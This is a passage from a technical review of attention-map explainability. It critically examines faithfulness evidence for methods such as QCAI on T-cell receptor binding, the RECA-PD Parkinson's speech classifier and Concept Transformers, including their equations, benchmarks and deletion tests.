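Papi and colleagues suggest that averaging over heads and layers could also improve timestamps, but Yeh and colleagues found evidence against this. They studied the medium-sized version of Whisper, which has 384 cross-attention heads. They fed its transcript back to the decoder one character at a time, then estimated when each word ended using dynamic time warping, an algorithm that finds the best path through a map without moving backwards in time. They counted a prediction as correct if the word was right and its estimated end was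 within 50 milliseconds of the true one.

On TIMIT, a standard set of phonetically transcribed recordings, averaging all the heads gave an F1 score of 42.4. Averaging only the ten heads with the most concentrated weights, chosen separately for each recording, gave 80.7. The best single head scored about 90, but identifying it required the correct answers. Most heads don't follow the timing of the words, so including them makes the average less accurate. The two studies used different speech models, but their results suggest that the best map for timestamps need not be the one that agrees best with saliency.

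This is expected, because the correct timestamp is when the speaker said the word, which doesn't depend on the model. A head can track that moment precisely and still have little influence on the output. A model may also recognise a word partly from the sounds around it, and a faithful map would then include those sounds and give a less exact timestamp. Yeh and colleagues found that gradients gave worse timestamps than the selected heads, with a score of 63.2, although they computed the gradients for larger pieces of words. That result is therefore weak evidence of which method is more faithful.

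A subtitling program can safely time words using attention heads chosen because their maps look like alignments. Choosing heads this way to explain predictions would favor plausible maps, whether or not they are faithful. To find out why Whisper misheard the name of a drug, someone would need to change the audio and see whether the transcript changes.

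## Protein-binding models and gradient-corrected attention

Gradients are much faster to compute than the saliency maps used for the speech models, and they can supply some of the information that attention weights leave out. The usual correction multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, as Serrano and Smith did for one of their rankings. In a model that ends right after the attention, multiplying by the gradient of the output score gives the attended vector's exact contribution to that score. When more layers follow, the product is an estimate of that contribution, based on the effect of a very small change in the weight.

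Researchers have applied this correction to models of the immune system, where they can compare the resulting maps with measured molecular structures.

### Receptors, peptides and TULIP

T cells recognise infected or cancerous cells through receptors on their surface. Cells break proteins into short fragments, called peptides, and display them on carrier proteins called MHC molecules. A T cell can respond when its receptor binds to both a peptide and the MHC molecule holding it. The receptor has two chains, alpha and beta, each with a loop called CDR3 that is especially important for recognising the peptide. Knowing which receptors bind which peptides would help researchers design vaccines and cancer treatments.

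Proteins are chains of amino acids, or residues, so a Transformer can process residues much as it processes words. *Quantifying Cross-Attention Interaction in Transformers for Interpreting TCR-pMHC Binding* mainly examines TULIP, a model with separate encoders for the peptide and the two CDR3 loops. TULIP's binding score depends on how probable the peptide's sequence is, given the loops. To compute this score, TULIP takes the queries from the peptide and the keys and values from the loops.

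### Why methods for self-attention don't fit

A peptide of nine residues and a loop of thirteen give a cross-attention map with nine rows and thirteen columns. Many explanation methods assume a square map. Attention rollout, for example, averages each layer's map A with the identity matrix I, which stands for the residual connection, and multiplies the results from layer to layer:

Rₗ = ½(Aₗ + I)Rₗ₋₁

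In self-attention, row 3 and column 3 refer to the same item, so the diagonal represents what each item keeps of itself. In the peptide's map, row 3 is a peptide residue and column 3 is a loop residue. The map therefore has no such diagonal, and multiplying it by the next layer's map does not trace one sequence through the network. The map also gives no scores to the query side, the peptide.

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, had already published rules for maps of this shape. They first correct each attention map:

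Ā = mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺

Here ∇A is the gradient of the chosen output with respect to the attention weights, ⊙ multiplies the two tables entry by entry, and ⁺ replaces negative results with zero. They also keep a table D of how the decoder's items have mixed, a table E of how the encoder's items have mixed, and a table C that links the two sides. Each cross-attention layer updates C:

C ← C + DᵀĀE

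The outer factors allow for context mixing on both sides, and the shapes fit whatever the two lengths are.

Chefer and colleagues tested the rules on DETR, an object detector whose decoder attends to image regions, by turning its maps into outlines of the detected objects. Even with a relaxed criterion for a correct outline, average precision was 13.1, compared with 5.6 for raw attention and 0.1 for a version of rollout. This shows that the maps cover the right objects, which is mainly evidence of plausibility. A deletion test on LXMERT, a model that answers questions about images, is more relevant to faithfulness. LXMERT kept most of its accuracy after they removed over 80 per cent of the image regions, starting with those their method ranked lowest.

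### Scoring both sides of the map

The protein researchers' method, QCAI, starts from the same product of gradient and attention, averaged over heads and without its negative entries. It then gives each residue on either side a score:

1. For a loop residue, on the key side, take the highest entry in its column of the corrected map. Separately, multiply the residue's key vector by its gradient and take the highest positive component. Keep the larger of the two numbers.
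2. For a peptide residue, on the query side, multiply the query vector by its gradient in the same way. Then estimate the query's share of the corrected map S by cancelling the keys, and again keep the larger number.
3. If the model has several cross-attention layers, keep each residue's highest score from any of them.

The cancelling in step 2 relies on the fact that, without the softmax and the scaling, the attention map is QKᵀ. Multiplying by a pseudoinverse, the nearest thing to an inverse for a matrix that has none, should therefore remove K and leave one row per query:

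S · K(KᵀK)⁻¹

The derivation has a gap because it treats S as the matrix product of the gradient and the attention, when S is computed by multiplying them entry by entry. That matrix product is undefined when the two sequences differ in length. S can still be computed, but only experiments can show whether its values measure importance.

The maps also depend on which output the gradient is taken from. TULIP's maps use the gradient of a loss that measures how badly the model reconstructs the amino acids, so they explain the reconstruction rather than a yes-or-no decision about binding. Where this gradient is positive, increasing the attention weight makes the reconstruction worse. Removing the negative entries would therefore discard the weights that improve the reconstruction, unless the code reverses the sign.

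### Comparison with crystal structures

For their reference, the researchers compiled 274 X-ray crystal structures of receptors bound to a peptide and an MHC molecule. They calculated the distance from each loop residue to the nearest peptide atom, and from each peptide residue to the nearest loop atom, and treated closer residues as more important. They also ran deletion tests, replacing the four highest-ranked residues of a loop, or the seven highest-ranked residues of the peptide, with blank tokens.

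| Measure | Method | Peptide | CDR3 alpha | CDR3 beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC for contact residues | QCAI | 0.602 | 0.549 | 0.549 |
| Hit rate, top quarter (%) | QCAI | 74.3 | 79.1 | 79.3 |
| Hit rate, top quarter (%) | Raw attention | 68.6 | 65.8 | 69.3 |
| Change in log-odds after deletion | QCAI | −1.470 | −3.328 | −3.498 |
| Change in log-odds after deletion | Raw attention | −0.691 | −2.734 | −3.250 |
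| Average drop in confidence | QCAI | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.045 |
| Average drop in confidence | Raw attention | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.039 |

The AUC is the probability that a map ranks a randomly chosen contact residue above a randomly chosen non-contact residue, so 0.5 is chance. QCAI beat all seven baselines, but its AUC was 0.549, so it ranked such pairs correctly only about 55 per cent of the time. It also caused the largest change in log-odds on all three sequences, but its average drop in confidence on the alpha loop was the smallest of the eight methods. The peptide test is hard to interpret because many of the peptides have only nine residues, so deleting seven leaves only two.

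The hit rate is the share of the top-ranked quarter of residues that are also among the closest quarter. A random ranking should therefore score about 25 per cent, or about 50 per cent if the cutoff is the top half. But QCAI's rate on the beta loop falls from 79.3 per cent at the first cutoff to 56.5 per cent at the second. A hit rate of 79 per cent is also hard to reconcile with an AUC of 0.549. If the cutoff actually kept the top three quarters, chance would be 75 per cent, close to QCAI's result. A score for random rankings would settle this, but the researchers report none.

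The baselines are a bigger problem. The researchers applied the attention-matrix methods to TULIP's self-attention layers alone, because those methods weren't designed for cross-attention, so the comparison doesn't show how well the plain cross-attention map would have done. QCAI did about as well when restricted to the cross-attention layers as it did in full, so much of its lead may come from using those layers rather than from the gradient. The researchers also left out the most obvious competitor, Chefer and colleagues' rules. They describe these rules as limited to other architectures, but the 2021 tests included an encoder-decoder model.

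### Whether contact shows what the model used

A crystal structure shows how the molecules touch, but TULIP receives only sequences and may predict binding from patterns that have little to do with contact, such as resemblance to receptors in its training data. Contact between two residues therefore doesn't prove that the model used them. An attention map that matches the structure meets a stricter standard of plausibility than one that only looks right to a reader, but it can still be unfaithful.

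The study's results illustrate the difference. All 274 receptors bind their peptides, so any prediction of "no binding" is wrong. The researchers split the complexes into halves by TULIP score, and the hit rates were nearly the same in the upper and lower halves: 75 and 74 per cent for the peptide, 79 and 79 for the alpha loop, and 81 and 79 for the beta loop. Agreement with the structures therefore barely depended on the model's binding score. CDR3 loops also tend to touch the peptide near their middle, so a map that always favoured the middle might do well for any model.

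Two of the structures contain receptors that differ by only two amino acids in the beta loop. QCAI gave high scores to two neighbouring contact residues in one receptor and lower scores to the same region in the other, although the region touches the peptide in both. The second map therefore matches its structure less well, but it is still faithful if the change in sequence made TULIP rely on other residues. Replacing those residues and measuring the change in the binding score would help to show whether it did.

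Models can also benefit from residues that don't touch the peptide. *Rational Multi-Modal Transformers for TCR-pMHC Prediction* (Li, Yin et al., 2025), a follow-up by the same team, compares models trained on different parts of the receptor. On an independent test set, a model given the peptide and only the beta CDR3 loop had an AUC of 0.517 for predicting binding, hardly better than guessing. With all the CDR loops of both chains, the AUC was 0.694. Replacing one chain's loops with its full sequence raised it to about 0.75. A faithful map of such a model might have to highlight residues far from the peptide, which the structural benchmark would count as errors.

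Li and colleagues also use the hit rate to decide when to stop training. This may well produce better models, but it selects for maps that match the structures, so a high hit rate afterwards is weaker evidence that the maps are faithful.

### The sign of an attention weight

An attention weight is never negative, so it can't show whether an input supported the prediction or opposed it. People usually take a bright region as a reason for the answer. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often that reading is wrong. Their test has three steps:

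1. Find the input x* with the largest explanation score w(x*), ignoring its sign.
2. Remove x* and calculate ΔC, the model's original confidence in its prediction minus its confidence without x*.
3. Count a violation if w(x*) · ΔC < 0, meaning that the score and the measured effect have opposite signs.

For raw attention, a violation means that removing the most attended input made the model more confident. In the three-item example from the introduction, raw attention fails the test if we remove an item and rescale the other weights, but passes if we only set its vector to zero. Attention multiplied by the gradient passes either way. Liu and colleagues averaged their results over three ways of removing an input.

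The study tested nine explanation methods on nine datasets. The "simpler attention models" in the table are mostly recurrent and convolutional text classifiers, while the two Transformers, LXMERT and VisualBERT, answer questions about images.

| Explanation method | Violations, simpler attention models (%) | Violations, Transformers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 42.5 | 46.8 |
| Raw attention | 30.9 | 45.4 |
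| Attention × vector length | 24.4 | 42.3 |
| Input × gradient | 12.1 | 50.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 9.5 | 41.9 |
| Attention × gradient | 6.9 | 28.7 |
| Attention rollout | – | 43.4 |
| Partial relevance propagation | – | 46.1 |
| Transformer attribution | – | 26.5 |
| Chefer and colleagues' rules | – | 21.2 |

Every method had some violations. In the Transformers, raw attention was barely better than random scores, and even the best method got the direction of an effect wrong about one time in five. The two columns differ in task as well as architecture, but depth probably contributes to the gap. When Liu and colleagues added layers to the simpler models, violations increased for almost every method.

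They argue that gradient-corrected attention succeeds largely because it can show direction, but a further experiment suggests that this is only part of the reason.

| Score | Yelp (%) | AG News (%) | VQA 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 31 | 28 | 40 |
| Attention × sign of the gradient | 16 | 18 | 27 |
| Attention × size of the gradient | 15 | 7 | 25 |
| Attention × gradient | 2 | 3 | 6 |

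Adding only the sign corrects the top input's direction without changing which input ranks highest. If only the size is added, every score stays positive, so any fall in violations must come from ranking a different input highest. Adding the size reduced violations at least as much as adding the sign on all three datasets, so a method can do fairly well without showing direction at all. Chefer and colleagues' rules discard negative products, as QCAI does, but they had the fewest violations in the Transformers because the inputs they rank highest are more likely to support the prediction. On a map that discards negative products, a dark area may be irrelevant or may be strong evidence against the answer.

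The test checks only the top-ranked input and counts a tiny rise in confidence the same as a large one. If removing one image region hardly changes a Transformer's output, noise alone could push the violation rate towards 50 per cent. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge the usual weakness of deletion tests, that the altered inputs are unfamiliar to the model. A low violation rate is therefore a minimum requirement for a map that people will read as a list of reasons, but it is weak evidence about the rest of the ranking.

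### Many corrections under one name

There are many ways to combine the gradient with a model's internal values. Grad-CAM, a popular method for convolutional image classifiers, averages the gradient over all positions to get one weight for each feature channel, then makes a heatmap from the weighted sum of the channels. A vision Transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, has no exact equivalent of those channels, so applying Grad-CAM to one requires choosing a layer, a set of internal vectors or attention weights, and a way of averaging the gradients.

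*Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 175 papers that did this. Only 26 justified their version or identified an earlier paper as its source, while 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks. By the paper's count, one standard vision Transformer allows well over 100 plausible maps for the same image and class. In its examples, some maps highlighted the dog in the photograph and others the dog's surroundings. An author could choose the most convincing map without readers being able to tell.

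Cross-attention leaves fewer options for producing an image heatmap. Wall and colleagues find that when words supply the queries and image patches supply the keys and values, only the normalised patch vectors and the attention map keep the layout of the image. Everything the block computes afterwards has one row per word rather than one per patch. But each word still has its own map in each layer, and in their example with BLIP, a model that matches images to text, changing either the word or the layer substantially changed the highlighted regions.

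QCAI is also sensitive to such choices. Averaging the scores from different cross-attention layers, instead of keeping the highest, lowered the AUC on the alpha loop from 0.55 to 0.50, which is no better than chance.

### Whether a corrected model is explainable by design

QCAI is a separate method applied to a finished model, so it doesn't make TULIP explainable by design as defined in the introduction. The researchers likewise call QCAI a post-hoc method and leave models that are explainable by design to future work. *TCR-EML*, which proposes explainable layers for the same prediction task, objects that post-hoc methods do not explicitly model biochemical mechanisms such as known binding regions.

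Some models with attention can still be explainable by design, without a gradient correction or any other added method. If the network ends with a weighted average and a linear layer, a developer could display each vector's signed contribution to the output instead of its attention weight. This would explain the output in terms of the attended vectors, though context mixing could still separate those vectors from the raw inputs. In a deeper model like TULIP, one attention map can't provide an exact breakdown of the output, and the corrected map is a new approximation that needs its own test of faithfulness.

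## A Parkinson's speech classifier built to be explainable

RECA-PD, a classifier built by Zhong and colleagues, predicts from a speech recording whether the speaker has Parkinson's disease. They designed it so that its own attention weights would serve as the explanation, without a separate method like QCAI. Between 70 and 90 per cent of people with the disease develop voice or speech problems, sometimes years before marked motor symptoms, so recordings could help doctors detect it early. A doctor would also want to know what in the speech led to the prediction.

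A speech classifier can use measurements that specialists understand, such as the length of pauses, or speech embeddings, which are the internal vectors of a large speech model. Embeddings tend to give more accurate predictions, but nobody knows what their individual numbers mean. RECA-PD combines the two with cross-attention, as the model it revises did.

### The earlier model and its softmax

Gimeno-Gómez, Botelho and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Interpretability in Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Parkinson’s Diagnosis*, took their embeddings from a version of Wav2Vec 2.0 trained on 436,000 hours of speech in 128 languages. It outputs a vector of 1,024 numbers for every 20 milliseconds of sound. They added 35 measured features, each with a single value per recording, in four groups:

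- Articulation features describe the resonant frequencies of the vocal tract.
- Glottal features describe how the vocal folds open and close.
- Phonation features include jitter and shimmer, which are small irregularities in pitch and loudness.
- Prosody features include pitch, energy and the length of pauses.

The features supplied the keys, and the embeddings supplied the queries and values. Each column of the map was labelled with a feature, but a weight in the column for pauses multiplied part of an embedding, not a measurement of pauses.

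The softmax also ran along the wrong axis. The model computed two tables of weights, both with a column for each feature. One had a row for each time step, and the other had a row for each of the 1,024 embedding dimensions. The softmax made each row sum to one, but the model used each column as weights over the time steps or dimensions, and the columns did not sum to one. A recording of 3.5 seconds has 175 time steps, so the 35 columns of the first table sum to 5 on average. For a recording ten times as long, they sum to 50 on average.

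As Zhong and colleagues point out, the size of the output therefore depended on the recording's length. The published scores were not proper weights on the vectors they multiplied, and readers could not reliably compare the scores between recordings.

The equations imply a further problem, which Zhong and colleagues do not mention. To match the length of the queries, the model copied each feature's value many times. The raw score of feature f at time step t is then

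eₜf = gₜ · xf

where xf is the value of the feature and gₜ is a number that depends only on the embedding at that step. So the feature with the largest value always gets the most weight, or the one with the smallest value if gₜ is negative. The model can't learn to attend to pauses rather than jitter. Gimeno-Gómez and colleagues found that attention consistently differed between patients and healthy speakers, but it would have differed even if only their measurements did.

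They warned that high attention to a feature does not necessarily indicate an impairment, and that the explanations had not been medically validated.

### Four tokens with known contents

RECA-PD uses the same 35 features but makes them the source of the values. It works as follows:

1. Four separate encoders, each with three linear layers, turn the articulation, glottal, phonation and prosody features into one token each. A token here is a vector of 1,024 numbers.
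2. The speech embeddings supply a query for every time step, and the four tokens supply the keys.
3. The softmax runs over the four tokens, so the weights at each time step sum to one.
4. The model uses these weights to average the tokens, averages the results over time and passes the final vector to the classifier.

If X contains the embeddings, U contains the four tokens, and W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices, the attention step is

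Q = XW₁, K = UW₂, V = U

A = softmax(QKᵀ/√dₖ), Z = AU

The values are the tokens themselves because the value projection, the matrix that would normally transform them, is the identity.

This design avoids most of the problems that made earlier maps hard to interpret. The model does no context mixing between the four aspects, so the articulation token can hold only articulation measurements. It has a single attention layer, so nobody has to choose among dozens of maps, and a small classifier directly follows that layer. The items on the map also have names that speech specialists know.

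Zhong and colleagues say the identity projection prevents the tokens from interacting before they are averaged. The separate encoders already prevent this, and an ordinary value projection would not change that because it transforms each token independently. The identity projection does make the design simpler.

A residual connection could have undermined the design by adding the embeddings to the attention output. Neither paper describes one, and Zhong and colleagues state that they left the earlier model's other modules unchanged. As described, RECA-PD has no bypass like the one that made a sheep pain classifier's map irrelevant, and the embeddings can affect the prediction only by changing the attention weights.

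### Accuracy and the ablations

Zhong and colleagues tested the model on PC-GITA, a set of recordings from 100 speakers of Colombian Spanish, half of them with Parkinson's disease. Each group had 25 men and 25 women. The speakers held vowels, repeated syllables quickly, read words, sentences and a passage aloud, and gave a short monologue. No speaker appeared in both the training and test data of the same split.

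The researchers compared four versions. M1 is the earlier model, and M2 corrects its softmax axis. M3 also uses the raw features as values instead of the embeddings. M4 is RECA-PD. The table shows F1 scores in per cent, averaged over five training runs.

| Speech task | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 (RECA-PD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vowels | 65.7 | 62.0 | 62.2 | 62.8 |
| Words | 73.1 | 74.4 | 65.5 | 70.3 |
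| Rapid syllables | 77.0 | 77.0 | 67.7 | 74.3 |
| Sentences | 77.7 | 79.6 | 70.3 | 78.0 |
| Read passage | 76.1 | 81.3 | 59.5 | 75.4 |
| Monologue | 76.9 | 77.2 | 58.4 | 66.5 |
| Monologue in ten clips | 77.6 | 76.4 | 66.3 | 73.8 |
| Syllables, sentences and monologue together | 77.5 | 79.2 | 75.9 | 77.3 |

On the combined tasks, RECA-PD did about as well as the earlier model, and both had an accuracy of 77.9 per cent. On separate tasks it usually did somewhat worse, especially on the monologue, where each speaker provides only one recording. Cutting each monologue into ten clips recovered much of the loss. The scores varied by several points between splits, as expected with 100 speakers, so small differences mean little. On this evidence, the more transparent design is a little less accurate.

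M3 was much less accurate on separate tasks. Zhong and colleagues infer that raw features lack the representational power for competitive detection. But the description of M3 suggests that its attention had no effect, because it averages identical copies of the same features, and any weights that sum to one return those features unchanged. M3 would then classify from the features alone. Its average over the six original tasks is 63.9, almost the same as the 64.1 that Gimeno-Gómez and colleagues reported for a features-only model on the same dataset.

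### The evidence for the explanations

Zhong and colleagues describe their explanations as more consistent and more clinically meaningful than the earlier model's. The explanations are more consistent because, with the corrected softmax, the four weights now always sum to one. The argument for clinical meaning is that information must pass through the named tokens to reach the classifier. Zhong and colleagues illustrate the result with one randomly selected recording.

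The paper reports no deletion test, no comparison with other importance scores and no assessment by clinicians. It acknowledges that doctors and patients may not understand the four categories, and that the weights don't show how severe a problem is. The accuracy scores can't substitute for the missing evaluations, because a model can classify well with a misleading map, as Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial models did.

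The case for faithfulness therefore rests on the architecture, which Zhong and colleagues argue makes the weights "directly correspond to speech aspects and drive the downstream classification". The published equations are enough to examine this claim.

### What the equations imply

Averaging over time simplifies the model considerably. If aₜₖ is the weight on token k at time step t, and uₖ is that token, the classifier receives

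z = (1/T) Σₜ Σₖ aₜₖuₖ = Σₖ āₖuₖ

where T is the number of time steps and āₖ is the token's average weight over the recording. Only these four averages and the four tokens affect the prediction. Someone could shuffle the rows of the map in time and the prediction would stay exactly the same. So although the model computes separate weights for every 20 milliseconds, a peak in prosody at a particular word does not show that the timing of the peak mattered.

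Each aspect's contribution to the average is āₖuₖ, which depends on both its attention weight and its token, although Zhong and colleagues write that it is "determined solely by its own attention weight". If the classifier were linear, the aspect would add āₖ(θ·uₖ) to the output score, as in the contribution formula from the introduction. The classifier in the earlier model normalises its input and then applies a nonlinear function, so this split is not exact, but the contents of the token still affect the score.

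The token may also be evidence for either class. Suppose RECA-PD predicts Parkinson's disease for someone whose articulation is normal, and the articulation token has the largest weight. That token could be evidence against the prediction, outweighed by the other three together. A doctor who read the map as a list of symptoms would then look for a problem in articulation, the one aspect that the model had treated as healthy.

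The weights also don't show how much evidence there was in total, because they sum to one whether a speaker has severe symptoms or none. Zhong and colleagues make the same criticism of the earlier model with its softmax corrected. In that version, each feature's weights sum to one across the recording, so they can't show the feature's absolute importance. The criticism applies equally to Zhong and colleagues' own weights across the four aspects.

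### How the queries can carry the answer

The speech embeddings cause the most serious problem. They supply the queries that determine the weights, although they don't enter the average themselves. If the embeddings reveal whether a speaker has the disease, the model can encode that in the weights.

In an extreme case, the four encoders could ignore the measurements and produce the same tokens for everyone. Suppose the classifier is linear and these fixed tokens have scores of +2 for articulation, −2 for glottal, and 0 for phonation and prosody. The embeddings could still produce different attention weights for patients and healthy speakers.

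| Speaker | Articulation | Glottal | Phonation | Prosody | Output score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With Parkinson's disease | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | +1.2 |
| Healthy | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −1.2 |

This model would classify both speakers correctly without using any of their measurements. The weights would drive the classification, but the map's attribution of the diagnosis to articulation would be wrong. The map might still look convincing, because articulation problems are common in Parkinson's disease and it would consistently highlight them across patients.

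Bai, Liang and colleagues (2020) showed in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* that ordinary training can produce this behaviour. Their film review classifier computed its query from the whole review, but could attend only to the first five words and four extra tokens, "A", "B", "C" and "D". The extra tokens were the same in every review, so their contents carried no information about it. In a version that summed the weighted vectors, the model put 68.0 per cent of its attention on "A" for positive training reviews and 93.4 per cent on the other three for negative ones. The later layers could then distinguish the classes by which tokens received the weight.

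*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar failure in L2X, a method that trains one network to select important inputs and another to predict from them. When L2X could select only one pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, it still identified the digits with 96 per cent accuracy. The first network recognised the digit and encoded the answer in the pixel's position for the second network to read.

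RECA-PD could behave the same way, since its queries contain far more information than its map displays. But this is less likely than in Bai and colleagues' classifier, where the first five words usually reveal little about a film. RECA-PD's speech measurements are useful, and M3 reached an F1 score of 75.9 on the combined tasks, apparently without using the embeddings.

RECA-PD averages 71.2 on the six original tasks, about seven points more than M3. The ablations don't show whether the gain comes from the encoders, which can combine the measurements in more complex ways than M3 can, or from the embeddings, which now influence the prediction through the weights. Training RECA-PD with all weights fixed at one quarter would help separate the two explanations, because the embeddings would then have no effect.

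### A deletion test for RECA-PD

Because there are only four tokens, a researcher could extend an ordinary deletion test to all fifteen non-empty combinations. This would show whether the most heavily weighted token usually has the largest effect. It would also reveal redundancy, which is likely because the glottal and phonation features both describe vocal fold vibration.

But this test can't detect when the attention weights themselves carry the answer. In the example with fixed tokens, deleting the articulation token and rescaling the other weights changes the patient's score from +1.2 to about −0.67. Articulation would therefore appear essential, even though the model never used the patient's articulation measurements.

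The deciding test is to remove a token's information about the speaker and leave everything else in place. For each recording, a researcher would save the original weights, replace the articulation token with one from a random speaker performing the same task, and run the classifier again. Repeating this with many replacement speakers, and then for the other three aspects, would give the average effect of each aspect's measurements. If the weights are a good guide to importance, replacing heavily weighted tokens should change the output most. In the example with fixed tokens, no replacement would change the output.

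Another useful test would be to swap all four tokens at once, combining a healthy speaker's tokens with a patient's weights and vice versa. If the predictions mostly followed the tokens, the diagnosis would rest mainly on the measurements. If they mostly followed the weights, it would rest mainly on the embeddings, and the names on the map would be misleading. Neither test needs retraining, and both use tokens that the encoders produced from real speech, although some combinations of tokens and weights might still be unusual.

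*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) retrains image classifiers after shuffling the labels for named concepts among the images, so that the labels no longer carry information about the correct class. RECA-PD could also be retrained with the measurements shuffled among speakers, which would show how accurate it could become through the weights alone. Any accuracy reliably above 50 per cent on new speakers would have to come from the embeddings. This would show what the architecture can do, but the replacement test would still be needed to find out what a particular trained model does.

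Bai and colleagues also propose a way to prevent such shortcuts. They first train the rest of the network with random attention weights, then freeze it and train only the attention layer. The later layers can't learn to infer the answer from the weights, because random weights contain no information about it. In RECA-PD this would force the encoders to make the tokens informative. However, the embeddings could still reveal that a speaker has Parkinson's, and the attention layer could then put the most weight on whichever token favoured that diagnosis. The map would highlight real evidence, but the model would have selected it to match a diagnosis already derived from the embeddings.

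## Image classifiers that decide through named concepts

RECA-PD's designers inferred its faithfulness from its architecture. Rigotti, Miksovic and colleagues had already made a similar argument for image classifiers, supported by a proof, in *Attention-based Interpretability with Concept Transformers* (2022). Their Concept Transformer replaces the last part of a classifier and bases the decision on named concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wings or the shape of its beak. They call its explanations "faithful by design", a claim that Kibria and colleagues repeat in their review. The main step of the proof is correct, but it guarantees less than "faithful by design" implies.

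### How a concept affects the class score

An ordinary image model, called the backbone, first turns the image into one vector per patch. The Concept Transformer then works as follows:

1. Each patch vector supplies a query.
2. Each concept has a learned vector, which supplies a key and a value. These vectors are the same for every image.
3. A softmax over the concepts gives each patch a set of attention weights that sum to one.
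4. The model averages the values with these weights, applies a linear output layer and averages the results over the patches.

Let αₚₖ be the weight that patch p gives to concept k, and P the number of patches. Multiplying the value vectors by the output layer gives a table of numbers βₖᵢ, one for each concept k and class i. The score of class i is then

Lᵢ = (1/P) Σₚ Σₖ αₚₖβₖᵢ = Σₖ γₖβₖᵢ, where γₖ = (1/P) Σₚ αₚₖ

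and a softmax over the classes turns these scores into probabilities. Concept k contributes exactly γₖβₖᵢ to the score of class i.

Here the table of β values is the same for all images, whereas in the text classifiers a vector's score changed with every text. A developer could therefore publish the table once with the maps. Without it, as with RECA-PD, readers can't tell from the map whether a concept counts for or against the predicted class.

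The fixed values also mean that an image affects the prediction only through the attention weights, so the weights completely determine the prediction. In RECA-PD this was an extreme case that might occur in training, but the Concept Transformer is designed to work this way. A reader depends on the concept names to know what the weights mean.

### What the linear path guarantees

Rigotti and colleagues' proof concerns the class m that a concept favours most, meaning the class with the largest β for that concept. If someone sets the concept's weight to zero, the probability of class m must fall. To see why, write rᵢ for what the other concepts contribute to class i:

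Pr(m) = exp(rₘ) / Σᵢ exp(rᵢ − γₖ(βₖₘ − βₖᵢ))

The difference βₖₘ − βₖᵢ is positive for every class i other than m, so setting γₖ to zero makes the denominator larger and the probability smaller.

This holds only if the other weights stay fixed. If they are rescaled to sum to one, the probability can rise instead, as the score did in the three-item example from the introduction.

Rigotti and colleagues also state that a concept's weight correlates positively with the probability of the class it favours. The softmax can reverse this too. Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and two concepts that both favour A. Per unit of weight, the first concept adds 1 to A's lead over B and the second adds 3. Since the softmax makes the two weights sum to one, A's lead is 3 − 2γ₁, where γ₁ is the first concept's weight. Across images, that weight would therefore correlate negatively with A's probability.

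The formula describes a model with one attention head, but the experiments used several. Each head has its own β values, and the published code averages the map over the heads. Suppose a concept has a β of +2 for some class in one head and −2 in another. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 in the two heads add 1.2 to the score, while weights of 0.2 and 0.8 subtract 1.2. The averaged weight is 0.5 in both cases, so the averaged map, unlike a single-head map, doesn't determine the output.

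The proof also does not use the concept names. If a developer swapped the names of two concepts, every prediction would stay the same and the proof would still hold, but the explanations would be wrong.

### Training attention on human annotations

The names get their meaning from an extra term in training. Rigotti and colleagues minimise

L_total = L_class + λ‖A − H‖²

where L_class is the usual classification loss, A is the attention map, and H contains the weights that human annotations call for. The last term adds up the squared differences between the two tables, and λ sets how much they matter. If annotators marked a red wing, for example, training pushes the patches that show the wing to attend to the concept of red wings.

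Rigotti and colleagues call this "plausibility by construction", because the model learns to highlight what an expert would point to. The loss rewards agreement on the training images but can't ensure it on new ones. It also doesn't measure which visual evidence the model used to produce the weights.

They tested the model on three datasets. In the simplest, the model decides whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, and the concepts are the ten digits. With 7,000 training images, accuracy reached 99 per cent whether or not they used the extra loss. With only 100 to 500 images, the loss raised accuracy by about 5 per cent. In one error, the model called an 8 odd because it gave the concept "9" more weight than "8". The digit looked rather like a 9.

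CUB, the second dataset, has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Rigotti and colleagues kept 108 of its 312 annotated attributes. Accuracy was 76.9 per cent without the concept annotations and 88.0 per cent with them, a gain of 11.1 points, although they report it as 8.2. The best of the other models they list reached 86.5 per cent.

The remaining dataset, aPY, contains everyday objects in 32 classes with 64 attributes, such as "wheel" and "furry". Here the researchers varied λ. The last column gives accuracy on aPascal, a part of aPY.

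| λ | Error against concept labels | Accuracy on aPY (%) | Accuracy on aPascal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.246 | 61.2 | 84.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.115 | 60.1 | 85.1 |
| 1 | 0.086 | 61.3 | 85.6 |
| 2 | 0.074 | 61.5 | 85.8 |
| 5 | 0.060 | 61.2 | 85.4 |

The error against the concept labels fell by a factor of four, while accuracy hardly changed. The model in the top row classified objects about as well as the others, even though its concepts didn't match their names. All five models have the same linear path, so a user can't tell from the path or the accuracy whether the names are right. Concept accuracy also fell sharply without supervision in a later classifier of pain in sheep.

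The paper's one quantitative test of faithfulness uses the bird images. Rigotti and colleagues ranked the patches by each patch's highest weight on any concept, then added them to an empty image in that order. The chance of recognising the bird reached half its maximum after 34 patches, compared with 60 in random order. The ranking is therefore informative, but any ranking that put the bird before the background would probably have beaten random order too. Because the test ranks patches rather than concepts, it also doesn't show whether the model used the concepts named in the map.

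### Supervised attention in a sentiment classifier

Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019) had already shown in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* that training attention on human annotations can make it more convincing without making it faithful. They trained a BiLSTM classifier to identify one party's sentiment towards another in a sentence. Annotators had marked the words that express the sentiment, and an extra loss pushed the attention weights towards those words.

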